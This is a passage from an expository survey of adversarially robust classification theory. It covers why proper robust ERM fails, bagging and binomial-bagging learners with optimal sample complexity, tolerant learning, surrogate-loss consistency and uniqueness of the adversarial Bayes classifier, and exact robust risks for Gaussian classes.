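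The construction also relies on perturbation sets with unlimited detail. Defeating 10 examples takes about 10 million holes in every ball, and defeating 100 takes about 10^81. If each perturbation set has at most k members, n examples have at most nk possible perturbed inputs. A class of VC dimension v can label these in at most (enk/v)^v ways, by a standard counting result called Sauer's lemma. It therefore cannot produce all 2^n patterns of robust mistakes once n is much larger than v log₂ k, so the adversarial VC dimension is finite and robust ERM learns the class. For a digital image with 3,072 colour values that can each change by up to 8 levels, k is at most 17^3072 and log₂ k is at most about 12,600. The guarantee for robust ERM may then require over ten thousand times as many examples as the VC dimension alone would suggest. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes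 do need a factor of log k.

### Halfspaces with artificial perturbation sets

That theorem uses ordinary balls as perturbation sets, but its class is unusual. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an ordinary class with specially constructed perturbation sets, and shows that every proper learner fails there too. The class consists of the halfspaces in two or more dimensions whose boundary lies within a distance W of the origin, a condition the paper compares to regularisation.

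For example, in the plane with W = 1 and n = 2, a circle of radius 1.02 around the origin can be divided into 15 arcs of 24°, one for each pair among six points. A line that touches the unit circle cuts off an arc of 22.7° from the larger circle, and this arc fits inside one of the 15. A line closer to the origin cuts off a longer arc. Every halfspace in the class therefore takes the value +1 somewhere on the larger circle.

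Let each point's perturbation set be the union of the five arcs whose pairs include that point, and label all six points −1. Points 1 and 2 then share the arc {1, 2}, so a halfspace that assigns +1 anywhere in that arc is wrong under attack at both points. If its boundary touches the unit circle opposite the middle of the arc, it is right under attack at the other four. Every halfspace thus fails on at least two of the six points, and for any two points, some halfspace fails on only those two. If P is uniform on four of the six points, the learner must make the same guess as before.

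For a general sample size n, the construction uses 3n points and one region of the sphere for each subset of n points. The perturbation set of a point is the union of all regions whose subset contains that point. The error again exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Regions for different n lie on spheres of different radii, so robust ERM fails at every sample size with a single family of perturbation sets. The argument depends on the limit W, because a halfspace whose boundary lay beyond the circle would label the whole circle −1 and make no mistakes.

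These perturbation sets are combinatorial objects. For n = 10, the circle has 30 million arcs, and each point's set consists of 10 million of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves consider such regions unlikely to represent any practical attack. The result does not apply to norm balls of a fixed radius, under which robust ERM does learn halfspaces. The first theorem has natural perturbation sets but an artificial class, and the second has the reverse. Neither settles what happens for neural networks under norm balls, a question Montasser and colleagues left open.

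### Why a majority vote succeeds

In the example on the line, the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃ has zero adversarial risk, although each of the three predictors is wrong somewhere and the vote is not in H. At 0.5 only h₁ outputs −1, so the majority outputs +1, and the same happens at the other two holes. The majority vote of three halfspaces that cut off different arcs of the circle likewise corrects their individual errors.

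The 2019 learner builds such a vote for any class with finite VC dimension v and any perturbation sets. In the realisable case, it works as follows.

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of about v training examples.
2. Replace each training example by all the inputs in its perturbation set. Group together the inputs that all the classifiers from step 1 label alike, and keep one from each group. The resulting list is finite.
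3. Put weights on the list and choose a classifier from step 1 whose weighted error is below 1/3. Raise the weights where it errs and choose again. This is boosting, and it continues until at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every input on the list.
4. Keep a small selection of the chosen classifiers whose majority is still right everywhere on the list, and output their majority vote.

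Step 4 needs about v* classifiers, where v* is the dual VC dimension. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, so v* is the largest number of classifiers that can give every possible pattern of answers as the input varies.

The vote generalises because it depends on few training examples. Each voter comes from about v of them, so about s = v·v* examples determine the whole vote. Fix which s examples these are. If the resulting vote has an adversarial risk above α, the chance that it makes no robust mistake on the remaining n − s examples is at most (1 − α)^(n−s). There are at most n^s ways to choose the s examples. Adding up these chances shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

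adversarial risk ≤ ( s ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − s).

The sum is over choices of training examples, not over members of H, so it does not depend on how many holes the class can put into a ball.

The drawback is that s can be large. The dual VC dimension v* can be as high as 2^(v+1) − 1, in which case the number of examples in the bound grows exponentially with v. For v = 10, v* can be 2,047 and s about 20,000. For halfspaces, v* is only of order v. Whatever the value of v*, the rule makes on the order of n^v calls to robust ERM, and Montasser and colleagues concede that it might not be practical. They asked whether the dependence on v could be linear, and the question stayed open for seven years.

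### Bagging brings the rate down to v/n

Montasser answered this question in August 2026 in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. Bagging, a technique from the 1990s, trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting predictors by vote. The robust version has these steps.

1. Draw a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
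3. Run robust ERM on them.
4. Repeat the first three steps about v* + log(1/δ) times and output the majority vote.

In the realisable case, the adversarial risk is at most a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all perturbation sets.

The central step of the proof is to fix the choice of perturbation before training the classifier. Let φ be a rule, fixed before training, that selects one input φ(x) from each perturbation set U(x). For a fixed φ, the error of a classifier at φ(x) is an ordinary error, and the relevant class still has VC dimension at most v, so by standard VC theory classifiers from robust ERM are rarely wrong at φ(x). This holds for every fixed φ, including the one that selects the input in U(x) at which the largest share of these classifiers, over random training samples, is wrong. So for most x, even the worst perturbation causes errors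 in only a small share of them. (Precisely, the average over x of the square of that share is at most a constant times v/n.) A single classifier may still be wrong somewhere in almost every perturbation set, but the locations of these errors change with the training sample, so a rule fixed in advance rarely selects them.

The learner has only one sample, so the rest of the proof replaces fresh samples with resamples of it. Each resample omits any given example with probability at least 1/e, and an omitted example serves as a fresh test point.

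The learner needs about v* calls to robust ERM, far fewer than its predecessor's n^v, and the calls can run in parallel, whereas boosting has to run sequentially. When no classifier in H is perfect, Montasser first uses one call to find the largest part of the sample that some classifier in H fits under attack, then boosts the bagging learner on that part. This takes about v* log n calls and gives an excess risk of order √(v log² n / n).

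Ordinary learning needs much less, since a majority vote over three ERM classifiers has the optimal rate, as Montasser recounts. For robust learning, he proved that fewer than v* calls are not enough in general if the learner knows the class only through those calls. For every v there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any such learner that makes at most v* − 1 calls has an adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. With v = 10, 2,046 calls can be too few.

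The case v = 1 and v* = 3 shows the obstacle. Suppose that two calls have returned f₁ and f₂, and that a third classifier is perfect. The construction contains two inputs, a and b, such that f₁ labels both −1 and f₂ labels both +1, while the perfect classifier labels a +1 and b −1. Nothing the learner has received distinguishes a from b, so it can only guess which gets which label, however it combines f₁ and f₂. A random renaming of the inputs, unknown to the learner, prevents it from telling a and b apart in any other way.

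### Optimal rates from a counting argument

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently published the same rate for the realisable case. They also removed the logarithms from the general case. They call their learner binomial bagging.

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the n training examples.
2. For each input x, compute the share b(x) of the 2^n resulting classifiers that answer +1.
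3. Answer +1 where b(x) is at least 1/2, and −1 elsewhere.

The proof for the realisable case starts by removing each example in turn, training the vote on the others, and checking whether the vote makes a robust mistake on the removed example. Let q be the number of examples for which it does, and for each of them fix a perturbed input zᵢ at which the vote is wrong.

If the vote without example i is wrong at zᵢ, then at least half of the classifiers trained without example i are wrong there. Half of all subsets omit example i, so at least a quarter of all 2^n classifiers are wrong at zᵢ. The classifiers are therefore wrong on average at q/4 or more of the q inputs, which implies that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.

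By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of mistakes on the q inputs when q is larger than v. Some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must then come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/v)^v) of all subsets. But robust ERM is right on every perturbation of every example it trained on. A classifier that is wrong at zᵢ cannot have seen example i, so all the subsets behind this pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do that. Hence

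2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/v)^v,

which is impossible once q exceeds 60v.

A fresh test point can be treated as an example removed from a sample of n + 1, so the expected adversarial risk is at most 60v/(n + 1). For v = 10, about 12,000 examples guarantee an expected risk of at most 5%. A single run of robust ERM can fail at any sample size, even when v = 1.

To get a guarantee with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri compute the vote for each initial segment of the sample with between n/4 and n − 1 examples, and let these votes vote again. When no classifier in H is perfect, a fixed threshold of 1/2 is too crude. They then average the shares b(x) over initial segments with between n/3 and 2n/3 examples, and use the last third of the sample to choose the threshold with the fewest robust mistakes. With A* for the smallest adversarial risk in H, the result is

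AR(ĥ) ≤ A* + C ( √( A* (v + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (v + log(1/δ)) / n ).

The learner thus needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α examples to come within α of the best in the realisable case, and (v + log(1/δ))/α² in general. Ordinary learning is the special case in which every perturbation set contains only x itself, and its known lower bounds match both figures. In the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

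That statement is about worst cases. Robust learning may need many more examples than ordinary learning for particular distributions, and far fewer for particular perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues mention the class of all classifiers with an adversary that can replace any input by any other. This class has infinite VC dimension, but only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realisable case a single example shows which one is right. How many examples a given pair of class and perturbation sets requires is still an open problem.

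The full procedure makes 2^n calls to robust ERM. A sampled version for the realisable case makes about v* + log(n/δ) calls for each of about 3n/4 initial segments, which is still many more than Montasser's learner makes. The guarantees for all these learners require each call to return an exact minimiser, which adversarial training of a network does not do. For a network with more weights than training examples, v/n is also likely to be above 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Neither of the two 2026 papers tests its learner on data. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

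Both papers are recent, and Montasser discloses that he used ChatGPT and Codex in developing several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof of the realisable rate is reassuring because it uses a different argument and is short enough to check by hand.

### Relaxations that bring proper learning back

Training, storing and running a vote among thousands of classifiers takes a lot of compute and memory. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition on H alone under which a single member can replace the vote. The projection number of H is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with it. If k is finite, a proper learner can output that member instead of the vote, and it needs of order (k v log k + log(1/δ))/α examples in the realisable case. In the class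 with 6 points and 15 classifiers, k is 15. At each hole, only one of the 15 classifiers disagrees with the majority, but every member of H disagrees with it at its own two holes, so no smaller k works. The projection number grows with n, and it is infinite for the class on which robust ERM fails at every sample size.

Tolerance keeps the hypothesis class H unchanged but weakens the benchmark. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced the idea in 2022 for perturbation sets that are balls. The learner faces an adversary with radius ε, but its risk only has to come close to the best risk H can achieve against an adversary with the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the definition to arbitrary perturbation sets by adding to each U(x) all points within distance γ of that set.

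They then showed that a small change to robust ERM is enough if the class is regular. This means that, for some fixed radius, every input lies in a ball of that radius on which the classifier gives the same answer throughout. Halfspaces are regular, and so are classifiers with sufficiently smooth boundaries. Classifiers with isolated holes are not. The learner picks a random distance r between αδγ/7 and γ, enlarges every perturbation set by r, and runs robust ERM once on the enlarged sets. Its output is a member of H. In d dimensions it needs of order

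v d log( d · Diam / (αγδ) ) / α²

examples, where Diam is the largest diameter of any perturbation set.

The factor d log(…) comes from a grid. If a regular classifier makes a mistake somewhere in a perturbation set, it is wrong on a whole small ball around or beside that input. A slight enlargement of the set contains the ball, and a fine enough grid has a point in the ball. So roughly (Diam/(αγδ))^d grid points can replace the infinite set, and robust ERM needs about v log k examples for finite sets of size k. The distance r is random to limit the effect of the enlargement. The smallest training error in H rises with r, but by at most 1 in total as r goes from 0 to γ. A random r is therefore unlikely to fall just after a steep rise, so enlarging the set slightly usually raises the error only a little. Without regularity, the same learner still works if one replaces v by the adversarial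 VC dimension of the class under balls of a fixed radius, provided this is finite.

Bounded halfspaces are regular, so this learner has a guarantee even for the 15 arcs on the circle, but the benchmark has changed. The perfect halfspace for a given P comes within 0.0023 of the neighbouring arcs. If γ is at least 0.0023, the enlarged sets reach into that halfspace, and every halfspace in the class has a risk of at least 1/4 on them. The learner then has to come close to a benchmark of at least 1/4 instead of zero.

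Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner had analysed a different learner, called perturb-and-smooth, which resembles methods that practitioners use and needs only ordinary ERM. It moves every training input to a random point within (1 + γ)ε and fits a classifier h to the result. To label a new input z, it takes the majority of h's answers on the ball of radius γε around z. The case with a perfect benchmark shows why tolerance helps. Suppose that the adversary moves x to z and the smoothed classifier gets z wrong. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. This ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)ε around x, from which the training noise came, and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^d of it. For an adversarial risk of at most α, it is therefore enough that h errs on the noisy inputs with probability at most

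(α/2) · (1 + 1/γ)^(−d).

With γ = 0.1, d = 10 and α = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10^(−12), and ordinary ERM needs on the order of v divided by this quantity examples. With no tolerance, the small ball shrinks to a point and the argument fails.

In 2025 the same three researchers found a simpler learner without the exponential dependence on d. It requires no regularity. Hanneke and Shaeiri call it "almost proper" because its output need not belong to H.

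| Learner | Examples, up to constants and smaller logarithms | Output | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging (Montasser) | v/α | Vote among about v* members of H | Original perturbation sets |
| Perturb-and-smooth | v(1 + 1/γ)^d/α | Smoothed classifier | Enlarged sets |
| Simplified learner of 2025 | v(log v + d log(1 + 1/γ))/α | Almost in H | Enlarged sets |
| Tolerant robust ERM (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | v d log(d · Diam/(αγδ))/α² | Member of H, for regular classes | Enlarged sets |

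The first three rows are for the realisable case, and the last holds in general. For bounded halfspaces in 100 dimensions and α = 0.1, the factors in front of the logarithm in the last row come to about a million. The number of examples bagging needs depends on neither d nor γ, so tolerance no longer reduces the number needed in the worst case. Tolerance can still remove the need for a vote, because tolerant robust ERM returns a single classifier from H after one call, but that call has to solve the worst-case problem on the enlarged sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a learner that can only draw random points from arbitrary perturbation sets may need on the order of (Diam/γ)^d draws.

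Tolerance alone does not make proper learning possible, even for classes of VC dimension one. In the example of three points on the line, raising the adversary's radius in the benchmark from 1 to 1.1, with the holes still at 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5, does not remove the difficulty. If P is uniform on 0 and 10, h₃ still makes no errors on either enlarged ball, so the benchmark is still zero. A proper learner that has seen only the point 0 must again choose between h₂ and h₃, with no information in the sample about which is better.

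## Training on a surrogate loss: when it also minimises robust classification error

The learners that vote among classifiers need robust ERM to minimise the number of robust mistakes on the sample, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst-case value of a surrogate such as the logistic loss. If the wrong classifier has the lowest surrogate risk, more data will not help. Theorists therefore leave sampling aside and study what happens to robust classification error as the surrogate risk on the whole population approaches its minimum.

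Let f assign a score to every input, and let the classifier answer +1 where f(x) > 0 and −1 elsewhere. The loss φ is a continuous function of the margin that never increases and tends to 0 for large margins. The adversarial surrogate risk is

S(f) = average over (x, y) of max { φ(y f(u)) : u in U(x) }.

The loss φ is adversarially consistent for a distribution P if, for every sequence f₁, f₂, … along which S approaches its minimum, the adversarial risk also approaches its minimum. The sequence represents the successive states of a training run. Both minima are over all measurable functions, not over a class H.

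### Convex losses without an adversary

Without an adversary, we can choose the best score separately at each input. If x has the label +1 with probability η, the expected loss of a score s is ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s). For the logistic loss, the minimum is at s = log(η/(1 − η)), which has the sign of the likelier label. With η = 0.75, the best score is 1.10 and its expected loss is 0.562, while any score with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least φ(0) = 0.693. A classifier whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum therefore cannot make many such mistakes. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent without an adversary exactly when it has a negative slope at 0, as the logistic and hinge losses do.

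At an input with η = 1/2, the best score is 0 and its sign is arbitrary. The choice of sign does no harm without an adversary, because either label is wrong half the time.

### Two classes that an adversary can always confuse

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts a counterexample from that paper. Both labels are equally likely, x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 for either label, and ε = 2, so the adversary can move any example to any point of the interval. A constant classifier attains the best adversarial risk, 1/2, and f = 0 attains the best logistic surrogate risk, φ(0) = 0.693.

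Now let fₙ be 1/n at x = 0 and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary moves every −1 example to 0 and every +1 example to a point other than 0, so the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n) on every example. The surrogate risk is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100, and it tends to the optimal 0.693 as n grows. But fₙ misclassifies every example the adversary has moved, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every n.

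The example does not depend on the isolated point. The linear scores fₙ(x) = x/n have worst-case margins between −3/n and −1/n, so again the surrogate risk tends to 0.693 and the adversarial risk is 1. Shrinking the weight brings the loss closer to that of f = 0 without changing the classifier.

The argument uses only one property of φ, that φ(s) + φ(−s) ≥ 2φ(0), which follows from convexity. It also depends on how a score of 0 is counted. Meunier and colleagues point out that some earlier papers counted it as a mistake for both labels. Under that convention no convex loss is consistent, even without an adversary, because on an input with η = 1/2 a score of 0 minimises the expected surrogate loss but is counted as wrong for either label.

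### Uniqueness of the adversarial Bayes classifier

In this example ε equals the length of the interval, 2, so nobody would expect a useful classifier. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) identifies more generally the distributions for which consistency fails. If the inputs have a probability density and φ(s) + φ(−s) is smallest at s = 0, as it is for the usual convex losses, then the loss φ is adversarially consistent for P exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier of P is unique up to degeneracy.

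Ordinary uniqueness would be too strict, since one can often relabel parts of the input space without changing the adversarial risk. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if they remain optimal however one relabels the region where they disagree. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

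*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example of how this can fail. Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the label be +1 with probability 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. With ε = 0.2, a threshold t misclassifies the +1 examples below t + 0.2 and the −1 examples above t − 0.2. As t moves from −0.2 to 0.2, errors on +1 examples rise at the same rate as errors on −1 examples fall, so all these thresholds are optimal. The table divides the line into four strips and shows each classifier's answer in each strip.

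| Classifier | −1 to −0.2 | −0.2 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold −0.2 | − | + | + | + | 0.40 |
| Threshold 0.2 | − | − | − | + | 0.40 |
| Mixed | − | + | − | + | 0.55 |

The two thresholds and the mixed classifier differ from one another only in the middle strips. The mixed classifier has much higher robust error than either threshold, because a perturbation can move every +1 example below 0.4 and every −1 example above −0.4 to a point it misclassifies. The thresholds are therefore not equivalent, and by the theorem the logistic loss is not consistent.

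The best attack moves the +1 examples between 0 and 0.4 to the left by 0.2 and the −1 examples between −0.4 and 0 to the right by 0.2. Both groups land on the two middle strips with the same density, so 30% of the data end up where the labels are equally likely and the best logistic score is 0. On either side, the attack can mix the remaining examples in a ratio of 1.8 to 1, for which the best scores are ±log 1.8 = ±0.588. The score function with these values has the smallest possible surrogate risk, 0.664. If we replace its zeros with 1/n in the strip from −0.2 to 0 and with −1/n in the strip from 0 to 0.2, the surrogate risk rises only to 0.666 for n = 100 and approaches the minimum as n grows. But for every n the classifier is the mixed one, whose adversarial risk is 15 percentage points above the optimum.

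More generally, Frank proved that, for data with a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no probability mass where the two labels are equally likely.

In another of Frank's examples, the optimal classifiers differ but are equivalent. The label −1 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and the label +1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.15, answering +1 everywhere gives the best adversarial risk, 0.10. Answering −1 on all or part of the strip from −0.1 to 0.1 gives the same adversarial risk, because an attacker can still move every −1 example to a point where the answer is +1 and cannot move any +1 example into the strip. So the logistic loss is consistent here. Consistency does not determine standard risk, though, which is 0.10 for the constant classifier and 0.06 for the one that answers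 −1 on the whole strip.

Whether uniqueness holds can depend on the radius. For the normal classes with means ±1 and variance 1, it holds if and only if ε < 1. For two normal classes with equal weights, the same mean and different variances, it holds at every radius. When the labels −1 and +1 have densities (1 + x)/6 and (1 − x)/3 on the interval from −1 to 1, it fails only at ε = √1.5 − 1, about 0.225, where a threshold classifier and a constant classifier tie. In the example with four strips, it fails at every positive radius, although the best classifier without an adversary is unique.

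Adversarial training on the logistic loss performs the same computation in all these cases. We cannot tell from its objective whether the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique. Checking would require the density, and even then Frank describes a general method only for one dimension. It is also not known which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier for small ε. In any dimension, if the best adversarial risk is zero, as it is when the classes lie more than 2ε apart, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent with one.

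### How much surrogate risk buys how much robustness

Consistency concerns a limit, but training stops at some positive excess surrogate risk, meaning S(f) minus its smallest possible value. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounds the excess adversarial risk in terms of this quantity. In the easy case, where the best adversarial risk is zero,

excess adversarial risk ≤ excess surrogate risk / φ(0).

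If the classifier is wrong somewhere in U(x), the margin there is at most 0, so the worst-case loss is at least φ(0). The adversarial risk is therefore at most the surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2, so a surrogate risk of 0.001 guarantees an adversarial risk of at most about 0.0014.

When the classes overlap, the bound needs a noise condition. Massart's condition requires η to stay at least some distance α from 1/2 everywhere. Frank imposes it on the data after an optimal attack, so η* below is the probability of the label +1 at a perturbed input. Write C(η) for the smallest value of ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s) over all scores s. If |η* − 1/2| ≥ α almost everywhere and C(1/2 − α) < φ(0), then

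excess adversarial risk ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · excess surrogate risk / ( φ(0) − C(1/2 − α) ).

The proof compares the score at x′, the point to which the optimal attack moves an example, with the scores elsewhere in the example's perturbation set. If f is already wrong at x′, the ordinary argument without an adversary applies. The new case is when f is right at x′ but wrong at another permitted point. If the margin at x′ is at least some β > 0, the worst-case loss exceeds the loss at x′ by at least φ(0) − φ(β), so the mistake raises the surrogate risk. If the margin is smaller than β, the score is too close to 0 for an input whose label is that predictable, which also raises the surrogate risk by a fixed amount. Choosing β to balance the two increases gives the constant (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62.

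For the logistic loss with α = 1/4, the whole factor is 20, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.001 guarantees an excess adversarial risk of at most 0.02. The factor grows quickly as α shrinks, reaching about 13,000 at α = 0.01. Frank gives an example that satisfies the condition by taking the distribution with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 and separating its two halves by a gap of at least 2ε. The optimal attack then leaves the data where they are, and α = 1/4. Without the gap, the original data still satisfy Massart's condition, but the attack creates a region with η* = 1/2, and no bound of this kind can hold. It is an open question which assumptions about the original data guarantee the condition after the attack.

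A third bound requires only uniqueness up to degeneracy. It uses the share of attacked data with |η* − 1/2| ≤ z, or more precisely H(z), the smallest concave function that is never below this share. With Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C((1 + θ)/2), the function that converts risks in the standard theory, let λ be the value at which Ψ(λ) equals one sixth of the excess surrogate risk. While H(λ) is small,

excess adversarial risk ≤ 6λ + 6 √( −2e H(λ) ln(2H(λ)) ).

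The right-hand side tends to zero with the excess surrogate risk, as consistency requires, but very slowly. For two normal classes with variance 1 and means 1.4 apart, and with ε = 0.2, Frank's estimate gives H(z) ≤ 16z. With the logistic loss, the bound then falls below 1 only when the excess surrogate risk is under about 10⁻⁸. The estimate of H grows without limit as ε approaches half the distance between the means. At least the factor of one sixth seems to come from the method of proof, and nobody knows how close these bounds are to the best possible.

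### Losses that are consistent for every distribution

The counterexamples all exploit scores near 0, so a remedy is to make such scores expensive. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when φ(s) + φ(−s) < 2φ(0) for some s. When both labels are equally likely, such a loss makes it cheaper to commit to either answer than to stay near 0. Two examples are

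- the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin ρ and stays there;
- the shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(s − τ)) with τ > 0, which Meunier and colleagues had proposed and conjectured to be consistent.

The shift is essential because the ordinary sigmoid satisfies φ(s) + φ(−s) = 1 for every s and so fails in the same way as a convex loss.

In the example with identical classes and ε = 2, the functions fₙ have a ρ-margin risk of 1 for every n. The constant score −ρ has a risk of 1/2, so the sequence no longer approaches the minimum. For this loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove, without a noise condition, that the excess adversarial risk is at most the excess surrogate risk. The loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier makes a mistake, so the surrogate risk is at least the adversarial risk. The two risks have the same minimum, and subtracting it from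 both gives the bound.

Both of these losses make robust ERM harder to optimise, because the problem is no longer convex even for linear classifiers and can have local minima. The ρ-margin loss is also flat at negative margins, so an example that the classifier gets wrong under attack contributes nothing to the gradient. If the starting classifier is wrong somewhere in every training example's perturbation set, gradient descent never moves. The shifted sigmoid is never completely flat, but at a margin of −10 with τ = 1 its slope is about 0.00002, against almost 1 for the logistic loss. Neural network training is already non-convex with the logistic loss, but switching to either of these losses still removes or shrinks the gradients from badly misclassified examples. Meunier and colleagues mention that convexity makes optimisation faster but do not measure the effect of giving it up. The consistency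 theorem applies to sequences that approach the global minimum and does not show how to find such a sequence.

### Linear classifiers and calibration

For a restricted class H, most results concern calibration, which is consistency at each input separately. A loss is calibrated if, for each x and η, whenever the average surrogate loss of scores from H approaches its smallest possible value, their average number of mistakes does too. Calibration and consistency are equivalent when there is no adversary and H contains all measurable functions.

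*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studies linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1 under ℓ2 attack, for which a robust mistake means a margin of at most ε. When both labels are equally likely, a calibrated loss must therefore have a higher expected value at every score between −ε and ε than at some score outside that band. No convex loss is calibrated, because its expected value is then lowest at 0. The shifted sigmoid is calibrated for any positive shift. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1, is calibrated if shifted by between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In an example with ε = 0.1, 10.4% of the inputs lay within ε of the boundary of the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss, against 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss, though the hinge classifier had the lower error on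 unperturbed inputs.

Adversarial training minimises the worst case of the convex loss over the perturbation set, but this is still not guaranteed to minimise robust classification error. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proved this for linear classifiers, neural networks and the class of all measurable functions.

Calibration does not guarantee consistency in the adversarial setting. Bao and colleagues claimed that it did in the original version of their paper. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) gave a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim and rewrote the paper in a corrigendum. The corrigendum also proves that convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers if the data satisfy Massart's condition. The example with four strips satisfies that condition, with η always 1/4 away from 1/2, yet the logistic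 loss is not consistent there over all measurable functions. By contrast, Frank and Niles-Weed report that Mao and co-workers proved in 2023 that the ρ-margin loss is adversarially consistent for typical restricted classes.

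## Gaussian classes in full dimension: exact errors of robust ERM

For Gaussian classes, one can calculate both the lowest possible adversarial risk and the risk of the classifier that robust ERM returns. Suppose the two labels are equally likely and x given y follows N(yμ, σ²I). The classes are then centred at μ and −μ, and every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise fills all d dimensions, unlike in models that confine the data to a subspace.

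### The adversarial risk of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weight vector θ makes a mistake somewhere in the perturbation set of x exactly when y x·θ ≤ ε‖θ‖*. In this model yx follows N(μ, σ²I) for both labels, so the margin y x·θ is normal with mean μ·θ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖₂. Hence

AR(θ) = Φ( −(μ·θ − ε‖θ‖*) / (σ‖θ‖₂) ),

and setting ε = 0 gives the standard risk. The attack subtracts ε‖θ‖* from the signal and leaves the noise unchanged. Multiplying θ by a positive constant has no effect, so only its direction matters.

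Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that no classifier has a lower adversarial risk than the best linear one. As in the one-dimensional example, the adversary can shift the two classes towards each other, here by any vector z within its budget. The classes become N(μ − z, σ²I) and N(z − μ, σ²I), and any classifier's error on them is at least Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ). The most harmful shift is the permitted z closest to μ. For that z, let θ = μ − z. Because z is the closest permitted shift to μ, no other permitted shift reaches further in the direction of θ, so ε‖θ‖* = z·θ. The formula then gives AR(θ) = Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ), which equals the lower bound.

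### Where accuracy and robustness conflict

Under ℓ2 perturbations with ε < ‖μ‖₂, the closest permitted shift points along μ. The best θ is then a multiple of μ for every such ε, and its adversarial risk is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ). The most accurate classifier is therefore also the most robust one.

Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε. The closest shift cancels every coordinate of μ that is smaller than ε in absolute value and moves the others towards zero by ε. The best weights are the coordinates that result from this operation, which is called soft-thresholding. Take σ = 1, and let μ have one coordinate equal to 2 and a hundred equal to 0.3. The standard optimum θ = μ uses all of them. Its signal is ‖μ‖₂² = 4 + 9 = 13 and its noise is √13 = 3.61, so its standard risk is Φ(−3.61), about 0.0002. With ε = 0.5, the attack subtracts 0.5 × (2 + 30) = 16 from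 the signal, leaving −3, and the adversarial risk is 0.80. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a standard risk of Φ(−2) = 0.023 and the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach, Φ(−1.5) = 0.067.

| ε | Robust optimum: first weight, other weights | Its standard risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of θ = μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9, 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | 0.0033 |
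| 0.2 | 1.8, 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 1.7, 0 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.797 |

The hundred weak coordinates together carry more information than the strong one, but an adversary with ε above 0.3 can reverse the sign of each one's mean. Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the geometry of the noise and that of the attack. The noise here has the same size in every direction, like an ℓ2 ball, while the attack's allowed perturbations form a cube.

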